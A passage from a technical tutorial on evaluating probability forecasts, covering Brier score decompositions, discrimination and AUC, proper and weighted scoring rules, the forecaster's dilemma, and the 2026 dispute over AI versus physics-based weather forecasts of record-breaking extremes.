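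Murphy's decomposition doesn't work on the successes alone. All the outcomes are then 1, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration, which would be 0.147 even for the calibrated example agent. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, call the components "not meaningful" when an evaluation includes only the extremes that occurred.

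### What grouping by outcome measures

Grouping by outcome does measure discrimination. The simplest measure is the gap between the two mean forecasts, f̄₁ − f̄₀. For any forecaster, the shortfall on successes and the excess on failures add up to one minus this gap:

(1 − f̄₁) + f̄₀ = 1 − (f̄₁ − f̄₀)

The example agent's errors of 0.33 and 0.50 add up to 0.83 because its forecasts were only 0.17 higher on successes than on failures. For a calibrated forecaster, the apparent pessimism about successes and optimism about failures are due entirely to a lack of discrimination.

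The gap also has a simple relation to how much a calibrated forecaster's probabilities vary. The covariance of forecasts and outcomes is b(1 − b) times the gap, whether or not the forecasts are calibrated. If they are, their errors are uncorrelated with them, as shown earlier, so this covariance equals the variance of the forecasts. Therefore:

f̄₁ − f̄₀ = Var(f) / (b(1 − b))

For the example agent, the gap is 0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17. This is also the proportion by which the agent's Brier score improves on the constant agent's (from 0.24 to 0.20).

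In Foulley's data, the model's forecasts of a home win averaged 24 points higher for matches that the home team won than for the other matches. For probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds, the gap was 28 points. For draws, the gaps were only 2 and 3 points. *Common Verification Methods*, a guide for meteorologists, recommends examining the spread of forecasts in each group as well as the means. It plots the forecasts for days when the observed temperature was −3 °C and days when it was −7 °C. The two sets have different averages but overlap a lot, so many individual forecasts don't distinguish the colder days.

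The gap is an imperfect measure of information because exaggeration widens it. The exaggerating agent's gap is 0.42 and the calibrated agent's is 0.17, although both rank the tasks in the same order. Measures based only on ranking avoid this problem.

If somebody delegates every task with a forecast of at least 0.8, the hit rate is the share of successes that meet this threshold, 40 out of 60, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of failures that meet it, 10 out of 40, or 25%. (The share of delegated tasks that fail, 10 out of 50, is a different quantity because it groups tasks by forecast.) Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For the example agent, it joins the points (0, 0), (0.25, 0.67) and (1, 1).

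The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for forecasts that carry no information about the order and 1 when every success has a higher forecast than every failure. Of the 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure, the agent ranks 1,200 correctly and ties on 1,000, so its AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71. The exaggerating agent has the same AUC. The reversed agent's AUC is 0.29, although its resolution and squared discrimination term are the same as the calibrated agent's.

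AUC can be fairly high even when the gap is tiny. Foulley's model had an AUC of 0.80 for home wins and 0.62 for draws. Its draw forecasts hardly varied, but the small differences still had some value for ranking.

Discrimination depends on the mix of tasks as well as the forecaster. The calibrated agent's AUC would drop from 0.71 to 0.60 if it attempted 90 easier tasks and 10 harder ones, and to 0.57 if it attempted 10 easier and 90 harder. The agent would know just as much, but there would be fewer pairs in which one task is easier than the other. A low AUC on a uniform set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would discriminate poorly on a varied set.

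An agent can discriminate perfectly and still give very bad probabilities. One that gives 0.2 before every success and 0.1 before every failure has an AUC of 1, but its Brier score is 0.39, worse than the 0.25 it would get from always giving 0.5. The whole score comes from miscalibration, so recalibrating 0.2 to 1 and 0.1 to 0 would make the forecasts perfect. Zhu and Ebert note more generally, in a tutorial on forecast verification, that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

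Resolution can be perfect even when discrimination is absent. Yates gives the deliberately absurd example of an analyst who forecasts even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) before every rise in the Dow Jones index and odd tenths at all other times. Resolution is perfect because each forecast value is always followed by the same outcome. But the forecasts could have the same average before rises as at other times, and an AUC near 0.5. A reader who noticed the code could predict the market perfectly, but would learn little by assuming that higher numbers meant a rise was more likely.

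Yates also splits the forecast variance into a part between the two outcome groups and a part within them, and treats the second part as "excess" variability, a response to things unrelated to the event. Foulley calls it noise. This interpretation is too harsh for a calibrated forecaster. In the example, the variance within the outcome groups is 0.033, five sixths of the total, yet the agent's forecasts contain no noise. They vary among the successes because some successes were easier to foresee than others.

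### Estimating the components

Murphy's formula is exact when forecasts take only a few values. Foulley's model gave 377 different probabilities of a home win for 384 matches, so most forecasts occurred only once. If an evaluator treats each distinct forecast as its own group, the success rate in nearly every group is 0 or 1, and the resolution looks almost perfect. For the calibrated agent, tiny differences between its 100 forecasts would raise the measured resolution from 0.04 to 0.24 and the measured miscalibration from 0 to about 0.20.

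Wide bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose one bin covers all forecasts from 0.4 to 0.8. The mean forecast and the success rate in this bin are both 0.6, so the miscalibration and resolution are zero. The components then add up to 0.24, but the actual score is 0.20. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains this mismatch. The components add up to the score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its bin average.

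Siegert's solution is to score the original forecasts, a recalibrated version of them, and a simple reference forecast such as the base rate.

miscalibration = original score − recalibrated score

resolution = reference score − recalibrated score

uncertainty = reference score

For the exaggerating agent, the three scores are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.24, which gives the same components as in the table. These differences always add up to the original score, but they can be negative if the recalibration is poor. Replacing the calibrated agent's forecasts with the single bin's rate of 0.6 would raise its score from 0.20 to 0.24, for a "miscalibration" of −0.04. Siegert points out that anyone who gets a negative value should keep the original forecasts as the recalibrated version, which here makes the miscalibration zero and the resolution 0.04.

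Small samples distort the components, much as they inflate the expected calibration error. Ferro and Fricker (2012) report in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard method overestimates miscalibration, underestimates uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. For 100 new tasks grouped by the calibrated agent's two forecast values, measured miscalibration would average 0.004 instead of zero. With ten groups of ten tasks, it would average 0.02, and measured resolution would average about 0.058 instead of 0.04.

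The recalibrated score would then appear to be 0.18, although no recalibration could really improve on 0.20. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that the decomposition gives too optimistic an estimate of the score recalibration could achieve.

An evaluator can estimate the expected excess in each group from the group's size and success rate, then subtract it. Ferro and Fricker propose a corrected decomposition with smaller biases, and show that no decomposition can remove the biases completely. Corrections can produce odd results in individual samples, such as a negative miscalibration. In the example, the observed rates happen to match the forecasts exactly, so subtracting the expected excess would give a miscalibration of −0.004.

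Dimitriadis and colleagues use the isotonic curve described earlier as the recalibrated version, which keeps their components from falling below zero. Their components match Murphy's when each distinct forecast is its own group and the success rates never fall as the forecasts rise. For the reversed agent, the success rates do fall, so the isotonic curve is flat at 0.6. Miscalibration is then 0.12 and resolution is zero, compared with 0.16 and 0.04 in Murphy's version, because the isotonic method doesn't count information that points the wrong way as resolution.

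Dimitriadis and colleagues call their components miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Their "discrimination" is what Murphy called resolution, and it comes from grouping by forecast. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, also treats "discrimination" and "resolution" as synonyms. "Discrimination" means something different in the decomposition that groups by outcome, where the calibrated agent's value is 0.007, compared with 0.04 in the isotonic decomposition.

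The isotonic method can still count chance variation as miscalibration, because its groups are fitted to the outcomes. For home wins, Foulley got a miscalibration of 0.012 with this method, but only 0.003 or 0.004 with two kinds of ordinary bins. The measured resolution rose by a similar amount, from about 0.064 to 0.073.

Grouping by outcome is easier in this respect because there are only two groups, however many different forecasts there are. The evaluator needs only the mean and variance of the forecasts in each group. For measures that need success rates at each forecast level, Bradley and colleagues found that fitting a statistical model to the data could improve the estimates, and that this helped most with a few hundred cases or fewer and for rare events.

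Yates's own decomposition needs no bins either. It uses the variances of the forecasts and outcomes, their covariance, and the overall bias:

Brier score = Var(x) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, x) + (f̄ − x̄)²

For the calibrated agent, this is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0.08 + 0 = 0.20. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) uses a decomposition of this type to explain why one of two models scores better on the same cases, without estimating the true risk in each case. But this type of decomposition can't isolate miscalibration, because a calibrated and an uncalibrated forecaster could have the same variance, covariance and mean.

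*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites these terms so that none can be negative. One term is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, which is zero for a perfect forecast. As with type 2 bias, zero is the wrong target for a forecaster who can't be perfect. The term is 0.084 for the calibrated agent and 0.0001 for the exaggerating agent, whose forecasts vary almost exactly as much as the outcomes do but are much less accurate than the calibrated agent's.

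### Other scores and tests of the components

Siegert's three-score method works for any score, so it also applies to forecasts of amounts. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper scoring rule (a score that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs) has a version of Murphy's decomposition. In 2020, Pohle extended the decomposition to all types of forecasts, including single numbers such as a mean. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extended the isotonic version in the same way and proved that its components still can't be negative.

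Measured resolution depends on the reference forecast, so a forecaster can look informative simply because the reference ignores an obvious trend. Siegert tested forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, using a score for whole probability distributions that is measured in degrees. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 relative to a forecast based on the previous summer, which captured part of the warming trend. Miscalibration was 0.002 degrees in both cases.

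In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed the first general test of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or resolution. They recalibrate each set of forecasts with a straight line instead of an isotonic curve, partly because a line is less likely to fit chance patterns. They also prove that the components stay non-negative if the evaluator fits the line by minimising the score being decomposed.

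A straight-line fit can miss real miscalibration. For the earlier agent with success rates of 30%, 30% and 90%, the best-fitting line is exactly the diagonal, so the linear method would give zero miscalibration, although Murphy's formula gives 0.02. Dimitriadis and Puke found no sign of curvature in their data, and their method allows curved terms where curvature matters.

The test needs special treatment when a component's true value is zero, because estimates can't fall below zero and so don't follow the usual bell curve around it. This case matters because a good forecaster should have zero miscalibration. Dimitriadis and Puke adjust the p-values for this, which can make the test too conservative.

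They applied the method to daily forecasts of how much the price of a leading American stock index future would vary, from 2008 to 2022. A model that used trading data from within each day had a score of 1.78, where lower is better. A standard model called GARCH scored 2.52. But the better model failed a calibration test (p = 0.001) and GARCH passed easily (p = 0.99). The decomposition resolves the apparent contradiction:

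| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using within-day data | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

The first model was miscalibrated, but this hurt its score very little compared with how much its better resolution helped. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules, which rely on calibration tests, could lead banks to reject the more informative forecasts. In their comparison of three methods for estimating the size of rare daily losses, the only method that passed the calibration test had the worst score.

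In a comparison of American inflation forecasts, professional forecasters had better scores than ordinary consumers, but the differences were typically not statistically significant. Separate tests of the components showed that the two groups were about equally well calibrated but that the professionals had significantly higher resolution.

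## Proper scoring rules and scores restricted to some outcomes

The Brier score can compare forecasters fairly only because they can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, and even the Brier score loses it when an evaluator counts only forecasts with certain outcomes.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when it reports the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and he published his solution in 1950. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f. Then:

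expected Brier score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if f = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. It equals −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of success and fails, its Brier score is 0.81 and its logarithmic score is 2.3. If it gives itself a 0.999 chance and fails, the scores are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if the agent forecasts exactly 1 and fails, and no number of good forecasts can offset that. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic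 score.

The table shows several scores for the 100 example tasks. The first four agents are from earlier sections, and the fifth is certain of success every time. Lower is better in every column.

| Agent (forecast on easier / harder tasks) | Mean absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (0.8 / 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.147 |
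| Optimistic (0.89 / 0.57) | 0.39 | 0.219 | 0.633 | 0.069 |
| Overconfident (0.94 / 0.31) | 0.35 | 0.214 | 0.654 | 0.162 |
| Exaggerating (1 / 0) | 0.30 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.333 |
| Always certain (1 / 1) | 0.40 | 0.400 | infinite | 0 |

The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between forecast and outcome, isn't proper. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.8 expects an error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it forecasts 0.8, but only 0.2 if it forecasts 1. This is why the exaggerating agent has the best mean absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no events, the linear score equals 1 minus the absolute error.

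Both proper scores rank the calibrated agent first. The Brier score ranks the overconfident agent second and the optimistic agent third, while the logarithmic score reverses that order, mainly because it heavily penalizes the overconfident agent's forecasts of 0.94 when that agent fails. The best possible forecast is the same under every proper score, but proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator should choose the score before seeing the results.

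### Counting only some outcomes

The last column of the table includes only the 60 successes. The agent that is always certain gets a perfect score, and the optimistic agent beats the calibrated one. If only successes count, a forecaster who has belief p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)². This is lowest at f = 1 whatever p is, so the best report contains no information about the forecaster's belief.

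Keeping the failures but giving them less weight causes a milder version of the problem. If successes have weight u and failures have weight v, the expected score is:

u × p(1 − f)² + v × (1 − p)f²

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best report:

f = up / (up + v(1 − p))

With u = 3 and v = 1, a forecaster that believes the probability of success is 0.4 should report 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 0.67. The logarithmic score leads to the same formula. The forecaster should multiply the odds it believes by u/v. If successes counted twice as much as failures, the best policy would be to double the odds on every task, as the optimistic agent does. Its weighted score would be 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the calibrated agent.

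The same thing happens with forecasts of amounts. Lerch and colleagues explain that, in general, if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the forecaster's true probability distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled to add up to 1. If only outcomes above some threshold count, the best report puts all its probability above the threshold. According to Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, a 2007 econometrics paper by Amisano and Giacomini proposed multiplying the logarithmic score by an outcome-based weight, and later papers showed that this favours forecasts with too much probability in the region of interest.

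### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem for forecasters the "forecaster's dilemma". If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and an honest forecaster will look bad. Their paper lists news coverage that judges forecasters this way, including articles about economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. As early as 1713, the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli pointed out that people may admire a foolish forecast if the unlikely event it predicted happens.

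Denrell and Fang (2010) also found that, in a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters, those who were more accurate on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Someone who correctly predicts a crisis may be skilled, but one correct prediction is weak evidence of skill unless we also know how often the same person predicted crises that never came.

A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. It uses the normal model described earlier, with two thirds noise, and compares the ideal forecaster with the exaggerating one, which adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerating one. But on the top 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the exaggerating one.

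The reversal follows from the averages in this group. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06. The ideal forecasts for them average a third of that, 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low. The exaggerated forecasts average 3.19, which is about 1.1 too high, so the constant exaggeration happens to bring them closer.

The problem grows as outcomes become less predictable. If noise makes up a share s² of the variance, the ideal forecast at outcome y is too low by s²y on average. Adding 2.5 to the forecast lowers the mean squared error only if that shortfall is more than 1.25. With s² = 2/3, this happens for outcomes above 1.875. With s² = 1/3, it happens only above 3.75, which about one case in 11,000 exceeds. Across the top 5% of outcomes, adding 2.5 lowers the mean squared error only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance.

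When outcomes are more predictable, a smaller exaggeration can still improve a forecaster's score. The best constant to add is the average shortfall in the scored group, which for the top 5% is 2.06 × s². With only 10% noise (s² = 0.1), that means adding 0.21 to every forecast. The incentive to exaggerate is most dangerous in fields such as economics and seismology, where even the best forecasts explain little of what happens.

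The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time did best. When they looked only at quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with constant volatility did best. When they looked only at quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. Chance may have contributed, since each group had only about ten quarters, but a sensible evaluation should not favour forecasts made with so much less information.

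### Putting the weights inside the score

An evaluator can emphasise extremes without this incentive by scoring every case and putting the weights on parts of the forecast. The usual starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates a whole probability distribution for an amount. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y for the actual outcome. Then:

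CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, add a weight w(z) for each threshold:

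threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

To emphasise heat above 40 °C, an evaluator could set w(z) to 1 above 40 and 0 below. The weighted score is still proper because it is a sum of proper Brier scores with fixed, non-negative weights. Cool days still count, because a forecaster who gave a high chance of exceeding 40 °C is then penalised at every threshold where the forecast was wrong.

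For example, suppose the temperature will be either 38 °C or 42 °C, with equal probability. An honest forecaster gives each a 50% chance, and an alarmist always says 42 °C.

| Average score, in °C | Honest | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all days | 1 | 2 |
| CRPS, only days that reached 42 °C | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS above 40 °C, all days | 0.5 | 1 |

The alarmist beats the honest forecaster only when the evaluator discards the cool days. With threshold weights, the alarmist still scores 0 on hot days but 2 on cool days, while the honest forecaster scores 0.5 on both.

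The censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk introduced in 2011, does the same for the logarithmic score. For outcomes above a threshold r, it is the ordinary logarithmic score, −ln f(y), where f is now the forecast's probability density. For outcomes below r, it is −ln F(r), where F(r) is the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. The score thus treats all the cool temperatures below r as a single outcome, so only their total probability matters, not how the forecaster divides it among them.

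The conditional likelihood score, from the same 2011 paper, divides the forecast density by the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold, and counts only the cases that exceeded it. The score is proper, but Holzmann and Klar point out that it does not depend on the forecast's overall probability of an extreme. A forecaster could give extreme heat ten times its true probability and still get the best possible expected score, provided that the relative probabilities of different extreme temperatures were right.

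In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the proper weighted scores restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. The table also includes a forecaster who always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
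| Exaggerating | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

Threshold weights had a similar effect on the scores of the economic forecasts. For growth in the current quarter, the more flexible model again scored better than the simpler one (0.052 versus 0.062) when the weights covered growth below 0.1%.

The choice of weights must not depend on what happened. An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing which days were hot could favour one forecaster, even if the score is proper for any fixed threshold. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for these methods, warns that some choices of weights also make a weighted score improper.

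These remedies need a probability distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one. A consistent scoring function is the counterpart of a proper score for such forecasts. For example, squared error is consistent for the mean because forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error.

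### Are weighted scores better at finding the better forecaster?

Weighted scores remove the incentive to exaggerate, but so does an ordinary proper score over all cases. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores are often no more likely to detect a real difference between two forecasters. Their test divides the average difference in score by its standard error. In one experiment, the outcomes followed a bell curve. One forecast was that curve, and the other had heavier tails. When the weighted scores covered only the far left tail, the test identified the correct forecast much more often with the ordinary logarithmic score than with the weighted scores.

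The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason for this. It shows that when one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful way to decide between them is to use the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. The difference in their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio. Weighted scores discard some of the information.

The lemma doesn't apply if both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues also tried an experiment designed to favour weighted scores. The two forecasts differed only for positive outcomes, and neither was correct. Weighted scores did better in one version, but in another they increasingly favoured the worse forecast as the threshold rose, because the 100 observations contained few or no extreme cases. If the true chance of an extreme is 0.1% and none occurs, a forecast of 0% scores better than the correct forecast. This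 bias is as misleading as the forecaster's dilemma but runs in the opposite direction, since the forecast that gives extremes the least probability scores best when no observation reaches the threshold.

Holzmann and Klar object that these experiments leave out the situation weighted scores are designed for. A forecast may be good in the region that matters and bad elsewhere, and a user who cares only about that region should prefer it to one with the opposite strengths. de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. An urn contains one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected logarithmic score is better by 0.20 because she is right about the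 blue balls. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, while Pam's estimate is twice the true value. The censored likelihood score counts orange and blue as a single outcome, and under it Jim's expected score is better by 0.07.

They also prove that if only one region matters, the most powerful test uses the censored likelihood. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two tests are for different questions. An evaluator who wants to know which forecast is closer to the truth overall should normally use an ordinary score, even when extremes are the main concern. A weighted score loses information, but that is justified when a forecast's performance elsewhere is irrelevant. A difference in a weighted score is also easier to interpret, as *Weighted scoringRules* argues, because it is clear which outcomes it concerns.

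### When missing a disaster costs more than a false alarm

Failing to warn of a flood can cost far more than warning of one that never comes. That difference should affect what people do with a forecast, but not the probability the forecaster reports. Suppose that protecting a building costs 1 and that a flood would cost 10 if the building were unprotected. The owner should protect it whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. This threshold already accounts for the high cost of a miss, so the score does not need to penalise misses more heavily.

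If the evaluator also gives floods ten times the weight, the owner counts the cost of a flood twice. By the formula above, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% should then report 34%, and the owner will pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The same forecast would also mislead a neighbour whose costs justify acting only above 30%. A report of 5%, the forecaster's actual belief, would lead both to the right decision.

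Evaluators can still include costs in a proper score. The simplest such score is the amount the owner would have paid by following the forecast, which is 1 if the forecast was above 10%, 10 if it was lower and a flood came, and 0 otherwise. Misreporting can't improve the expected score, because an honest forecast always leads to the decision that is cheaper on average. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since it treats forecasts of 20% and 90% identically.

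Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Mark Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. An evaluator who cares mainly about large losses from missed events can give more weight to low thresholds and still have a proper score. The weights then describe the decisions people face and don't depend on whether the flood came.

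### What a single score leaves out

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that no proper score, weighted or not, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. Such outcomes are so rare that large relative errors in their probabilities may hardly change the expected score. The paper recommends checking directly whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether they exceed it by as much as forecast.

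The second check uses only extreme outcomes, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma by comparing them with the part of the forecast distribution in the same range. The earlier forecast centred on 41 °C looked 0.3 degrees too low for outcomes above 40 °C, which average 41.3 °C. But the part of the forecast distribution above 40 °C also averages 41.3 °C, so the forecast passes this check.

A single score also can't show the direction of a bias. Suppose one agent forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 on the easier and harder example tasks, where the success rates are 80% and 40%, and another forecasts 0.7 and 0.3. The first is 10 points too optimistic on every type of task and the second is 10 points too pessimistic. Both have a Brier score of 0.21, with a miscalibration of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.04, so neither the score nor its components distinguish them. To see the direction, an evaluator has to keep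 the sign of the errors, for example by reporting the overall bias across the 100 tasks, which is +0.10 for the first agent and −0.10 for the second.

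## The dispute over AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes

Physics-based weather models calculate the weather from equations for the motion and heating of the air. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now have smaller average errors than physics-based models. Researchers disagree about whether AI models can also forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Studies published in 2026 had conflicting results, largely because they grouped and scored the forecasts differently.

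### Errors on the records that occurred

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single value instead of a probability. A record was any value beyond the most extreme one for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. In the main test year, 2020, land areas had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These numbers count every grid point and time separately, so one heatwave can contribute many records.

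Across all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), especially the shorter ones. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and these errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES had much less of this bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in the training data, whereas physical laws let HRES extrapolate. One of them said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

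As shown earlier, even an ideal forecast of the mean looks too low for outcomes selected because they were high, and the gap usually grows as the outcomes get more extreme. This pattern alone isn't evidence of a cap, but HRES's smaller bias on the same events still needs an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma. They wrote that the error on observed records should not be the only criterion, and they added several checks. They counted how many records each model forecast, and found that the AI models forecast too few while HRES forecast roughly the right number. They also shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down, by a common multiple of their standard deviation at each place, to see how the number of false alarms changed as the model caught more records. At any given share of records caught, false alarms made up a smaller share of the records forecast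 by HRES than of those forecast by GraphCast. This is better evidence than the errors on observed records, because it includes false alarms and allows for the possibility that a model's forecasts are merely too moderate.

Another check included only the cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. Selecting cases by forecast is legitimate, but requiring both models to forecast a record excludes every false alarm that HRES alone raised.

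### The same forecasts under other scores

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, including the first study's lead author, scored one set of 2022 forecasts in several ways. They compared HRES with three AI models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the newer Aurora. All four started from the European Centre's analyses, its best estimates of the state of the atmosphere at a given time, and the team scored the forecasts against those same analyses.

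The outcome-weighted squared error is the mean squared error on observed records only, as in the first study. HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at all lead times.

The threshold-weighted squared error, a consistent score for single-number forecasts, includes all cases. Let x be the forecast and y the outcome, both measured from the old record, so that positive values are beyond it.

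| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | record | record | (x − y)² |
| Miss | no record | record | y² |
| False alarm | record | no record | x² − 2xy |
| Correctly no record | no record | no record | 0 |

Under this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. Even Pangu-Weather, which usually had the worst outcome-weighted error, often beat HRES.

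The reversal comes from false alarms, as the results for heat records show:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |

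For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. The outcome-weighted error leaves out HRES's 99 false alarms.

Whether HRES or Aurora is better depends on the user. If a user issued a warning whenever the model forecast a record, HRES would catch 26 more records than Aurora but raise 88 more false alarms. HRES would therefore be the better choice if a miss did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems quite plausible for dangerous heat.

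The threshold-weighted error, by contrast, penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the old record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C scores 4, but a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C scores 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases. Biegert and colleagues point out this threefold penalty and warn that the score may not suit users who mainly fear misses. They add that it arguably favours AI models, because those models are trained to minimise squared error.

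The penalty is heavier because the score rewards forecasts of the mean. By the formulas above, forecasting a value x beyond the record, instead of staying below it, changes the score by x² − 2xy for any outcome y. If the outcome averages m given the available information, the expected change is x² − 2xm. This is lowest at x = m when m is beyond the record, but when m is below the record, any forecast of a record makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who wants the best expected score will therefore predict a record only if the average outcome would be a record, which is usually not the case on a day with a 30% chance of record heat.

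### A mean forecast and a single simulation

A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. If the possible temperatures on each of a set of days follow a normal distribution with a mean of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C, the chance of a record is 31% each day. An ideal mean forecast is always 39 °C, so it misses every record. A simulation drawn at random from the same distribution uses the same information but forecasts a record on 31% of days, which is the correct frequency. It still misses 69% of the records, and 69% of the records it forecasts are false alarms.

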